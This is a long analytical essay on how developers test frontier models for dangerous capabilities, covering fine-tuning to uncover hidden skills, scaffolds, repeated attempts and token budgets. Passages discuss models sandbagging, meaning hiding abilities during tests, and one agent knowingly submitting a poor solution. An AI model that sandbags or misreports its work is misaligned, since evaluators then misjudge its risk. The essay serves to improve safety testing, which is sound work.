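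In many real cases, a model will have some of the abilities a task requires and need to learn others. It might know the relevant virology but not how to plan a six-month project. OpenAI's gpt-oss may have had a similar gap, because the company had removed hazardous biology from its initial training data and roughly halved some of the remaining biology data. After the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. That suggests attackers wouldn't gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. But Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's study, did not try putting the hazardous documents back, and they accept that doing so might teach the model more than RL had drawn out.

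### Objections to fine-tuning tests

Developers say that fine-tuning costs too much. A separate training run for each test and snapshot would be expensive, but developers could instead train one model for each area of risk. OpenAI did this for biology when it fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss and used the resulting model for a whole set of tests, including SecureBio's. A frontier model is still far more expensive to train than gpt-oss, and RL needs many attempts at each task. But the password experiments suggest that a first check for hidden skills can be small, since a few good demonstrations sometimes revealed almost all of the hidden skill.

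The shortage of training data is a more serious obstacle. Few people can demonstrate advanced weapons work, and not all of them should. OpenAI partly worked around this by having o3 create flawed protocols, but that only works when a suitable model exists and the mistakes are easy to generate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a method that uses no human-labelled answers can match or exceed human supervision on a variety of tasks. If that is also true of dangerous tasks, developers would need fewer experts to write training examples, though they would still need reliable tests.

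Fine-tuning can also create a dangerous model. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology, it kept the resulting weights private and described the method only in general terms. The added danger was modest, because anyone with similar resources could soon train the public model in the same way. A version of Mythos 5 trained specifically for weapons work would be much more valuable to steal. The developer could delete it after the tests, or train on harmless tasks that use the same skills. But the password experiments suggest that harmless tasks won't reveal a hidden skill if the model already performs as well as it can on them. Grafting might avoid this problem, since Le and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge using only school science questions. However, nobody has yet shown that it works on a model that learned to sandbag on its own.

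Finally, a developer may say that the tests are irrelevant when outsiders can't fine-tune the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that misuse testing is especially important for open models, because attackers can work directly on the weights with few restrictions. I think the objection is right about novices who use a closed model through an app, because they can't train it and a strong helpful-only version is a fair substitute for what they could reach with a jailbreak.

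The argument that a developer needn't fine-tune a model because outsiders can't is much weaker if a state might steal the weights. It also doesn't address sandbagging, where the purpose of fine-tuning is to find out what the model can already do. If a model can sandbag undetected, as GPT-6 Astra can when pushed, a developer that wants to claim that the model lacks a capability has a reason to fine-tune it even if no outsider ever could.

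## How much do better scaffolds and tools change the score?

Anyone who can send requests to a closed model through the developer's interface can build a new scaffold, the software around the model, even though most attackers can't change the model's weights by fine-tuning it. A developer's tests therefore need a scaffold at least as good as the one an attacker would build. How much this matters depends on how much a score changes when only the scaffold changes.

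### What a scaffold does during a test

A language model only produces text, so it can't attack a practice server or edit a file by itself. In a typical test run, the scaffold and the model take turns:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, the rules and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a reply that includes a tool request, such as a command to scan the server.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the reply, runs the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the conversation.
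4. The model reads the longer conversation and writes its next request.
5. The run ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget, and a scorer checks the result.

Researchers call this simple loop ReAct, and other scaffolds add steps to it. METR (2026) uses two scaffolds for most of its measurements. In one of them, Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

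The model can lose points at every stage. It may lack a tool that the task requires. A command may print so much text that it crowds out the instructions, so the scaffold has to shorten long outputs. When METR (2024) tried a public version of ReAct, the agent did very badly until METR made it shorten outputs and set a time limit on commands. The scorer may also reject a good answer because of its format. In its 2026 tests, METR found that its scoring code had disqualified some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, and re-scored them.

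Small faults matter more in long tasks. Suppose 2 percent of the model's tool requests fail for a technical reason, such as a dropped connection, and each failure ends the run. A 50-step run then has only a 36 percent chance of finishing (0.98^50). If the scaffold retries each failed request once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.04 percent of the time, and 98 percent of runs finish. Stopping rules can matter as much, because some models give up early and a scaffold can either accept that or tell them to continue.

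### Project Naptime and Meta's exploit tests

The best-documented jump in score dates from 2024. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included small programs with memory flaws, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. In its buffer-overflow tests, a model had to find an input that made a program print a score that normal use could never produce. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on these tests, where a full pass scores 1 and a partial solution earns some credit.

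Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought that Meta had made the task unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, so it couldn't reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. Their own scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and a way to submit answers for automatic checking, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also re-ran Meta's original prompt with one attempt and with twenty, so readers can separate the effect of the scaffold from that of extra attempts.

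| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The jump that critics cite, from 5 to 100 percent, compares Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo with a Naptime score that the model needed up to ten attempts to reach. Extra attempts explain only a small part of the jump. With Meta's prompt, the model scored 20 percent after twenty attempts, all from partial solutions, while in Naptime it scored 71 percent with a single attempt. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the debugger from the benefit of letting the model reason before it answered.

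The two weaker models gained much less, partly because they had trouble chaining several tool calls together. Poor instructions also held them back. Neither Meta's prompt nor Glazunov and Brand's original prompt said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over twenty attempts, a larger gain than it got from the tools.

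Naptime made less difference on the harder memory-corruption tests, where the model had to crash the program. Glazunov and Brand added an error detector to the tests with and without Naptime to make crashes easier to reproduce. With the detector, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.32 to 0.36 with one attempt and from 0.42 to 0.76 with twenty. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26. Some of the programs also had an easy, unintended way to crash. After the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's gain with twenty attempts shrank from 0.34 to 0.23.

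Naptime is strong evidence that a test can miss nearly all of an ability when it forbids tools and written reasoning, but it is weak evidence about current system cards, because developers now routinely supply both and the models it tested are long out of date. The work also soon moved beyond puzzles. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that Google's team used a successor system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

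### The unexplained gap on RE-Bench

Critics' other well-known example is the score of the model often called Claude Sonnet 3.6 on four RE-Bench tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Critics report that Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's. In its early 2025 system card for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reports a score of 0.24 and describes the improvement as very mild and within the noise. Sonnet 3.6's scores from the two testers therefore differed by about ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

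However, Anthropic ran a modified version of the tasks and warned that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. It did not say what the differences were. Slower hardware or a shorter time limit could lower a score on tasks that reward fast code. If METR took the best of several attempts and Anthropic averaged single ones, that would also explain some of the 0.30 gap. Nobody has publicly explained the gap, and the scaffold may be responsible for only part of it.

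The case is more useful for judging how much readers can learn from a list of techniques. Anthropic reported that in its autonomy tests it gave the model various tools, studied failed runs and rewrote its prompts to address them, included worked examples, and experimented with self-reflection and external memory. The list is respectable, but nothing in it would have led a reader to suspect that another group had scored more than twice as high with an earlier model.

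The newer Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a 97 percent success rate on a pass/fail version of all seven RE-Bench tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published logs. This scale differs from the one in the dispute, but developers can no longer plausibly cite a low RE-Bench score to support an inability claim about a leading model.

### When both scaffolds are competent

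METR's experiments are the best evidence for the view that scaffolds matter less than critics fear. In a 2024 study, METR tried to improve a GPT-4 agent, using 195 tasks in programming, system administration, research and question answering. The first scaffold offered only a command line and Python. With it, GPT-4 completed about 5 percent of the tasks after its initial training and about 30 percent after OpenAI trained it further.

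METR then added better prompts and more tools. It also used nearly 9,000 human ratings to train a selector that chose among eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the score from 30 to 38 percent, a gain too small to be statistically significant. METR concluded tentatively that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, since it had tried a limited range of techniques. It also noted that its tasks weren't particularly dangerous. OpenAI may have done less to train GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for a better scaffold to improve performance on them.

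The 2026 comparison found no statistically significant advantage for Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, over METR's general-purpose scaffolds. Many people had suspected an advantage because the companies have put a great deal of work into these products. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It compared their time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete half the time. It then resampled its data many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Triframe may have been slightly better than Codex, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

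To make the comparison fairer, METR read transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected the scores where a technical fault was to blame. It also tried a token budget four times larger for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which barely changed the result. The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because people mostly use them interactively, checking the work as it goes along, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which has instructions to keep to-do lists, once worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the end, and submitted it anyway.

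METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve both products. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. A developer that tested both models in only one of these scaffolds would therefore probably underestimate one of them.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, independent researcher Starace (2026) found larger effects for some models. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, another made the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap on the harder tasks was 14 points if crashed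 runs count as failures, and 28 points excluding runs affected by a software defect.

In Starace's tests, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. Starace had predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. So a developer can't assume that the scaffold will matter less as its models improve.

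The 28-point figure may overstate how much structured scaffolds help. The defect mostly hit the two structured scaffolds, and if it affected longer and harder runs more often, leaving those runs out inflates their scores. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the scaffolds' structure may not explain the whole gap. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, so a written plan may provide some of the planning that a reasoning model would have done unprompted. The gap could therefore be smaller in developers' tests, which usually have reasoning on.

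### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its score compares the model's actions with those of human players, so 60 percent doesn't mean that the model solved 60 percent of the games. In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on it. Its explanation, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), concerns the official harness, the software that runs the model in a test.

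The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

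OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation that runs the benchmark later measured an even larger effect with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent at best in the foundation's Standard harness, but reached 99.9 percent in its Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

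Context handling affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. At low effort, it scored 98.0 percent in the adapter and 17.5 percent in the Standard harness. A tester who used maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness, as OpenAI does to get what it calls an upper bound, would still have missed more than a third of the adapter score.

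ARC Prize defends reporting both numbers. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve the games, so it suits comparisons between companies. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. The higher number is the relevant one for an inability claim, because outside developers and attackers can use those features too.

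ARC Prize's testing policy now requires every result to name the harness used. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without accounting for the harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

These results are compatible with METR's. ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex all give a model the basics it needs for long tasks, and swapping one for another changed little. The largest gaps appeared where one set-up took away something the model relied on, such as written reasoning in Meta's test or the memory of its own reasoning in ARC-AGI-3. A developer is less likely than an outside group to make this mistake with its own model, because it knows how the model was trained. The mistake would lower scores most on dangerous tasks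 that last for hours, such as attacking a network, because the model has to learn from what it tried earlier.

### Would a different scaffold have rescued Opus 5's protein designs?

Anthropic's reason for ranking Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in biology depends on a similar question. In the 24-hour protein-design experiment, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other.

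Anthropic interprets this as a limit of the model. It says Opus 5 tends to build elaborate checking procedures, sometimes before it has any results to check, and to over-engineer details that make little difference. In its view, these habits make the model a poorer substitute for scarce experts on open-ended research. The account does not describe the prompt or the scaffold, and it includes no laboratory results showing whether Mythos 5's designs bind.

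In his review, thezvi rejects the argument. He says a user could compensate for both habits with better instructions and the model's lower price and higher speed. He also suspects that Anthropic set the reasoning effort too high, since the two runs used "max" and "high" and he had seen several suggestions that Opus 5 can do better with less. He mainly argues that the risk depends on what a smart user could get out of the model, and that no such user would let it sit idle for eight hours of a $10,000 project or watch it fail without trying to fix the problem.

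The definition of CB-2 supports him. It describes a well-resourced team using the model, so people would be present to supervise. They would need no scientific training to notice that the model had stopped responding, or that it had stopped trying to avoid GDF-11, a protein its designs were not supposed to target. Choosing the best of 30 candidate proteins does take expertise, and a team without it would still depend on the model's judgement. The result of an unsupervised run doesn't separate failures that any supervisor could catch from those that only an expert could.

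Other results favour Anthropic's reading. For ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Anthropic changed the scaffold so that it prompted a model to continue if it quit before using its 300 turns and had not yet achieved full control. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the benchmark's 16 stages. Mythos 5 still scored higher with the same prompting, averaging 10.80. thezvi also accepts that Opus 5 is weaker at chaining exploits and suspects that its smaller size is part of the reason.

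A reminder to continue might have helped the run that went silent, but it would not help a model that is busy with the wrong work, and could even prolong the checking. Such a model needs a scaffold that limits the time spent on verification, shows it how many hours remain and prompts it for a complete draft by the halfway point. Starace's results give some reason to think structure would help, because the planned and divided scaffolds recovered from mistakes more often than ReAct on the harder tasks. But structure can also make a model stick to a bad plan, as in METR's example of Opus 4.5 and its to-do list.

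Anthropic could find out by running the final version of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in both the original scaffold and the stricter one. Five runs of each combination would make 20 runs, with project budgets totaling up to $200,000. If Opus 5 delivered 30 designs about as good as Mythos 5's in the stricter scaffold, the original failure would have been behavior that a scaffold can correct, and Anthropic would lose this reason for ranking it lower. If it delivered 30 poor ones, the case for a real capability limit would be much stronger. Without such a test, Anthropic's conclusion and thezvi's objection are both plausible but unproven.

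### What naming a scaffold establishes

Anthropic notes that one of Opus 5's scores on AI research tasks came from a "standard scaffold". Readers learn from such a label that the model could act in steps and use tools, which rules out the worst mistakes in Meta's test. A fuller description can also let outsiders repeat the test or spot a missing tool. But neither the label nor a fuller description gives an estimate of *G*, the gain that better elicitation would bring. ARC Prize's two harnesses show that a reader could know a lot about one scaffold without guessing that another would add 37 points.

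Stein-Perlman's checklist recommended comparing the developer's scaffold with a public baseline, which can put a lower bound on *G*. Suppose a developer's scaffold gets 30 percent on a hacking test and a public one gets 42 percent with the same model and budget. Then *G* is at least 12 points, and the developer should use the higher score. If the public scaffold gets 25 percent, the developer has shown that its own scaffold does at least as well on this test as one an attacker could download.

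A developer's scaffold has to be compared with a strong baseline. In 2024, METR found that two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own most basic scaffold with the same model. A developer whose scaffold beat only those two would have shown very little. METR's 2026 comparison is a better example, because it used strong competing scaffolds and checked whether their failures were technical.

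Even a strong baseline can have the same fault as the developer's scaffold. If both discard the model's reasoning, both would produce low scores, and the matching results would look reassuring. A developer can guard against this by also testing with the settings from its own products, since attackers can often use those too. OpenAI found this fault on ARC-AGI-3 by examining Sol's attempts. Running the model with the settings from ChatGPT and Codex then showed how much the harness had lowered its score.

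## Do more attempts and longer reasoning reach a ceiling?

Once testers have chosen a scaffold, they can get more out of a model by paying for more computing, either to run each task more times or to let each run go on longer. An attacker can do the same without any special skill, so a claim that a model can't do something dangerous is stronger if the model's score had stopped rising before the testers stopped adding computing.

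### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Pass@k represents an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, and best-of-k represents one who has to choose among candidates and may choose badly. A third method is majority voting, in which the tester collects *k* answers and submits the most common one. This represents a person who wants a single fact, can't check it, and asks several times to see which answer comes up most often.

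Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 percent of the time. In five attempts, it has about a 92 percent chance of answering correctly at least once, but only about a 32 percent chance of answering correctly most of the time. The higher figure matters only if the user can tell which answer is correct. Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists a rival model, Grok 3, at 77.3 percent on a mathematics competition with one attempt and 93.3 percent with a vote among 64 attempts.

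The formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, applies to one task at a time, so a benchmark's average score can't be used as *p*. If a model has a 10 percent chance on every task, ten attempts raise its expected score from 10 to 65 percent. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its score is 10 percent with one attempt and still 10 percent with ten. When a system card gives only the single-attempt average, readers can't tell which case applies.

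Testers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample. They make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the successes *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, use this estimator, which they credit to a 2021 paper on code-writing models. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is about 78 percent. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 67 percent, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

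### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 26 percent. This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, found by solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05. With a hundred straight failures, the limit is about 3 percent.

An attacker may make more attempts than the testers did, and so may succeed where they failed. Suppose each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success. Testers who make ten attempts have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

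The calculation allows only for luck, and says little about how the model would do in a better scaffold.

Extra attempts also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *N* wrong attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and compared a sample of its marks with those of two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, which would produce a false success on at most about 0.5 percent of questions after ten attempts and 4.9 percent after a hundred. It also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so on this test it was more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it.

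### Anthropic's ten attempts and Google's recalculated score

Anthropic's early autonomy tests, such as those for Claude 3, used a generous form of pass@k, in which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The tasks were based on work that would take a human expert two to eight hours, according to an Anthropic evaluation report quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the company's safety policy.

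The rule makes Anthropic's warning threshold, passing at least three of the five tasks, easy to reach. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would reach it about 77 percent of the time. If Anthropic had allowed only one attempt per task, the same model would have reached it less than 1 percent of the time.

Stein-Perlman criticised Anthropic and OpenAI's later use of single attempts on AI research tasks, arguing that several attempts better reflect a model's usefulness because people can often try again or easily pick the best of several outputs. This argument is convincing when the task is to write a program that speeds up training, since a researcher can time each version and keep the fastest. Single attempts are more realistic when failure has consequences, such as when a failed intrusion alerts the victim. They also measure reliability, which matters if a company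 wants to know whether a model could replace staff.

One of Stein-Perlman's examples is Google DeepMind's only AI research test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By his account, the company first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow for multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Google's updated card gives 0.73 as the average normalised score on RE-Bench. The recalculation moved the same model's result from barely better than the starting solution to most of the way to an expert's.

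For example, if a model makes five attempts at a task and scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.75, its mean is 0.15 and its best is 0.75. Taking the best is reasonable on RE-Bench because the agent can check its score as it works. But readers need to know how many attempts the best score was chosen from, and the card's results table doesn't include that number. Google still concluded that the model had not reached its thresholds for machine-learning research.

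The term "multiple attempts" is also ambiguous. Google DeepMind uses it in its general benchmark results for any setting that lets a system select among candidate answers. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the term covers majority voting by Grok and an internal scoring method for Anthropic's models. None of these is pass@k, which uses the test to identify the successful attempt.

### Eight attempts at designing RNA

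Anthropic's RNA-design test shows how the choice between the mean and the best attempt affects a biological threshold. Anthropic ran the test with Dyno Therapeutics as an early indicator of whether a model could design new biological sequences. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that isn't described to it. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones with the highest possible scores. The data are unpublished, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

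Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic sampled eight attempts from Opus 5, each with a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. It set two thresholds for notable capability. The lower is a mean score above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the higher is a mean score above the best participant's.

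Opus 5 passed the lower mark on both prediction and design. One of its eight runs also beat the best participant at predicting the scores of the top 5 percent of sequences. That run could not meet the higher mark by itself, because the mark uses the mean of all eight. Anthropic also applies its marks only to the two older measures, and it had only recently added this one to distinguish between its latest models.

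Whether the mean is the right choice depends on what an attacker could check. An attacker with a laboratory could make the best design from each of eight runs, measure them all and keep the best one, so for design the best run matters most. Anthropic's main design score already counts only the best sequence the model proposes in each run, but Anthropic then averages those scores across the eight runs.

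Prediction is different because someone who needs predictions usually has no measurements to check them against, and so can't tell which of eight sets is the most accurate. That makes the mean a fairer measure. The run that beat the best participant did so at prediction, so it is weaker evidence of danger than an equally good design would have been.

When Anthropic gave the models the eight graded reports, it also allowed 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Together with the standard test, this gives only two data points, too few for a scaling curve. Because all three conditions changed at once, readers can't tell whether any increase in score came from the reports, the time or the tokens, or whether four million tokens would raise it further.

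The two conditions show that the ranking of models can depend on effort. Opus 5 had a higher median than Mythos 5 on both parts of the standard test, but it lost that lead when both models had the reports and more time. Anthropic could plot how scores change with the token budget by leaving out the reports, holding the time limit fixed, and running each model at 250,000, 500,000, one million and two million tokens. Eight attempts at each budget would take 32 runs per model.

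### How to draw a curve and read its slope

An elicitation scaling curve plots a score *y* against an amount of effort *x*, with the model, tasks, scaffold and scoring rule held fixed. McFadyen and colleagues measure effort in tokens. For each run *i*, they record its final score *sᵢ* and the number of tokens *κᵢ* it had used when it first reached that score. The curve is then

*y*(*t*) = (sum of *sᵢ* over all runs with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*) / *N*

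where *N* is the total number of runs. Suppose testers make four runs with a limit of 10 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The curve is at 25 percent with a budget of 2 million tokens, 50 percent with 5 million and 75 percent with 10 million.

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the limit:

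*g* = (*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget into percentage points per tenfold increase. In the example, the last doubling added 25 points, so *g* is about 83. McFadyen and colleagues treat values of *g* below 1 as weak remaining growth.

How fast a model's score was still rising when testing stopped is more informative than the total effort spent. Suppose one developer allows 50 million tokens per attempt, and its model's score rises from 20 to 26 percent over the last doubling. Another allows only 1 million, and its model's score has stayed at 26 percent through the last three doublings. If 50 percent would count as dangerous, both models are 24 points short. The first would reach 50 percent after four more doublings if it kept gaining 6 points each time. That would take 16 times as many tokens, so an attempt that cost $10 would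 cost $160. The second developer used far fewer tokens per attempt but has better evidence that more tokens wouldn't bring its model to 50 percent.

Such a projection assumes that the curve keeps its slope, but the curve may flatten. Even so, a developer that stops testing while the curve is still rising has to explain why it expects a flattening it hasn't observed.

Plotting success rate against budget need not cost more than measuring a single score at the highest budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets one spending limit per run and records costs and tokens along the way, so the same runs also give the success rate at every lower budget. This works most easily when a task has a clear moment of success, such as breaking into a server. For a task like RNA design, testers would need to save and grade the model's designs at intervals.

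Which budget the developer varies also matters. A reasoning-effort setting affects how long the model thinks before each step, while a token limit for the whole run limits how many steps it can take. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, and varied the total token limit. Readers can't determine from OpenAI's policy of testing at maximum reasoning effort alone whether the runs were long enough.

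### Do scores level off?

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular, which runs its own cyber evaluations. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

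These budgets are well within an attacker's means. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Most of Irregular's cost $20 or less, though a few of the hardest approached $100.

AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that more runs could shift its curves. It also can't say exactly how much of the effect comes from the models and how much from the scaffold, which summarised old material so that long runs could continue.

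McFadyen and colleagues then compared cyber tasks with other kinds of work. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks, and reused AISI's results on 71 short hacking tasks and one simulated company network, The Last Ones. The table gives the average gain from extending the budget beyond the top of the usual range for published tests. A curve counts as still rising if its slope at the limit is at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

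| Test | Budget per run, typical → extended | Average gain | Still rising at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking tasks | Up to 50 million tokens | Not given | All ten models |
| The Last Ones | Up to 100 million | Not given | Three of five models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 → 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 → 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
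| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 → 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | A few models |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

The gains in software are small partly because they are measured from a high starting point, since published software tests already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on the same research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, so a different outcome on one or two could change it noticeably.

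On The Last Ones, the curve of the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, apparently because the task was too hard for it. The newest model, Mythos Preview, completed most of the 32 steps on average before its curve levelled off, probably because few steps remained.

AISI did not find a general ceiling for cyber capabilities. It also reports in the briefing that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy also went well beyond the 50-million-token limit.

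### Why a fixed limit hides the longest tasks

AISI compared the tokens agents use with the time people take on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Token use grows with task length raised to a fitted power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. The pattern holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that the agents weren't simply wasting tokens. But individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

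A token limit therefore limits the length of task that a model can finish. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model fails such a task when a developer tests it with 2 million tokens, its failure is almost no evidence of what it could do with more.

AISI's headline measure is the time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for frontier models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model.

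The token limit also affects forecasts. Using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60 percent steeper. A developer that uses a trend measured under a low limit to decide when to test again could wait too long.

AISI has established the link between human time and tokens only for hacking and software. If it also held for Anthropic's RNA test, one million tokens would be a tight limit for work that takes people two to three hours. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include how many of Opus 5's runs used up their tokens, so it's unclear whether the limit was tight in practice.

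Reports of benchmark runs often leave out the limits set on the model. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 descriptions of runs on the five public benchmarks in their study, taken from benchmark papers, leaderboards, and developers' announcements and system cards. Of these, 69 percent gave no token limit, 77 percent gave no time limit and 56 percent didn't give the number of attempts per task. The benchmarks mostly measure ordinary skills, so the figures don't show how well companies document their dangerous-capability tests.

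### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or split them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. At the largest token budgets, the ten short runs did better on average on all five public benchmarks. The difference was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks in which the model uses tools.

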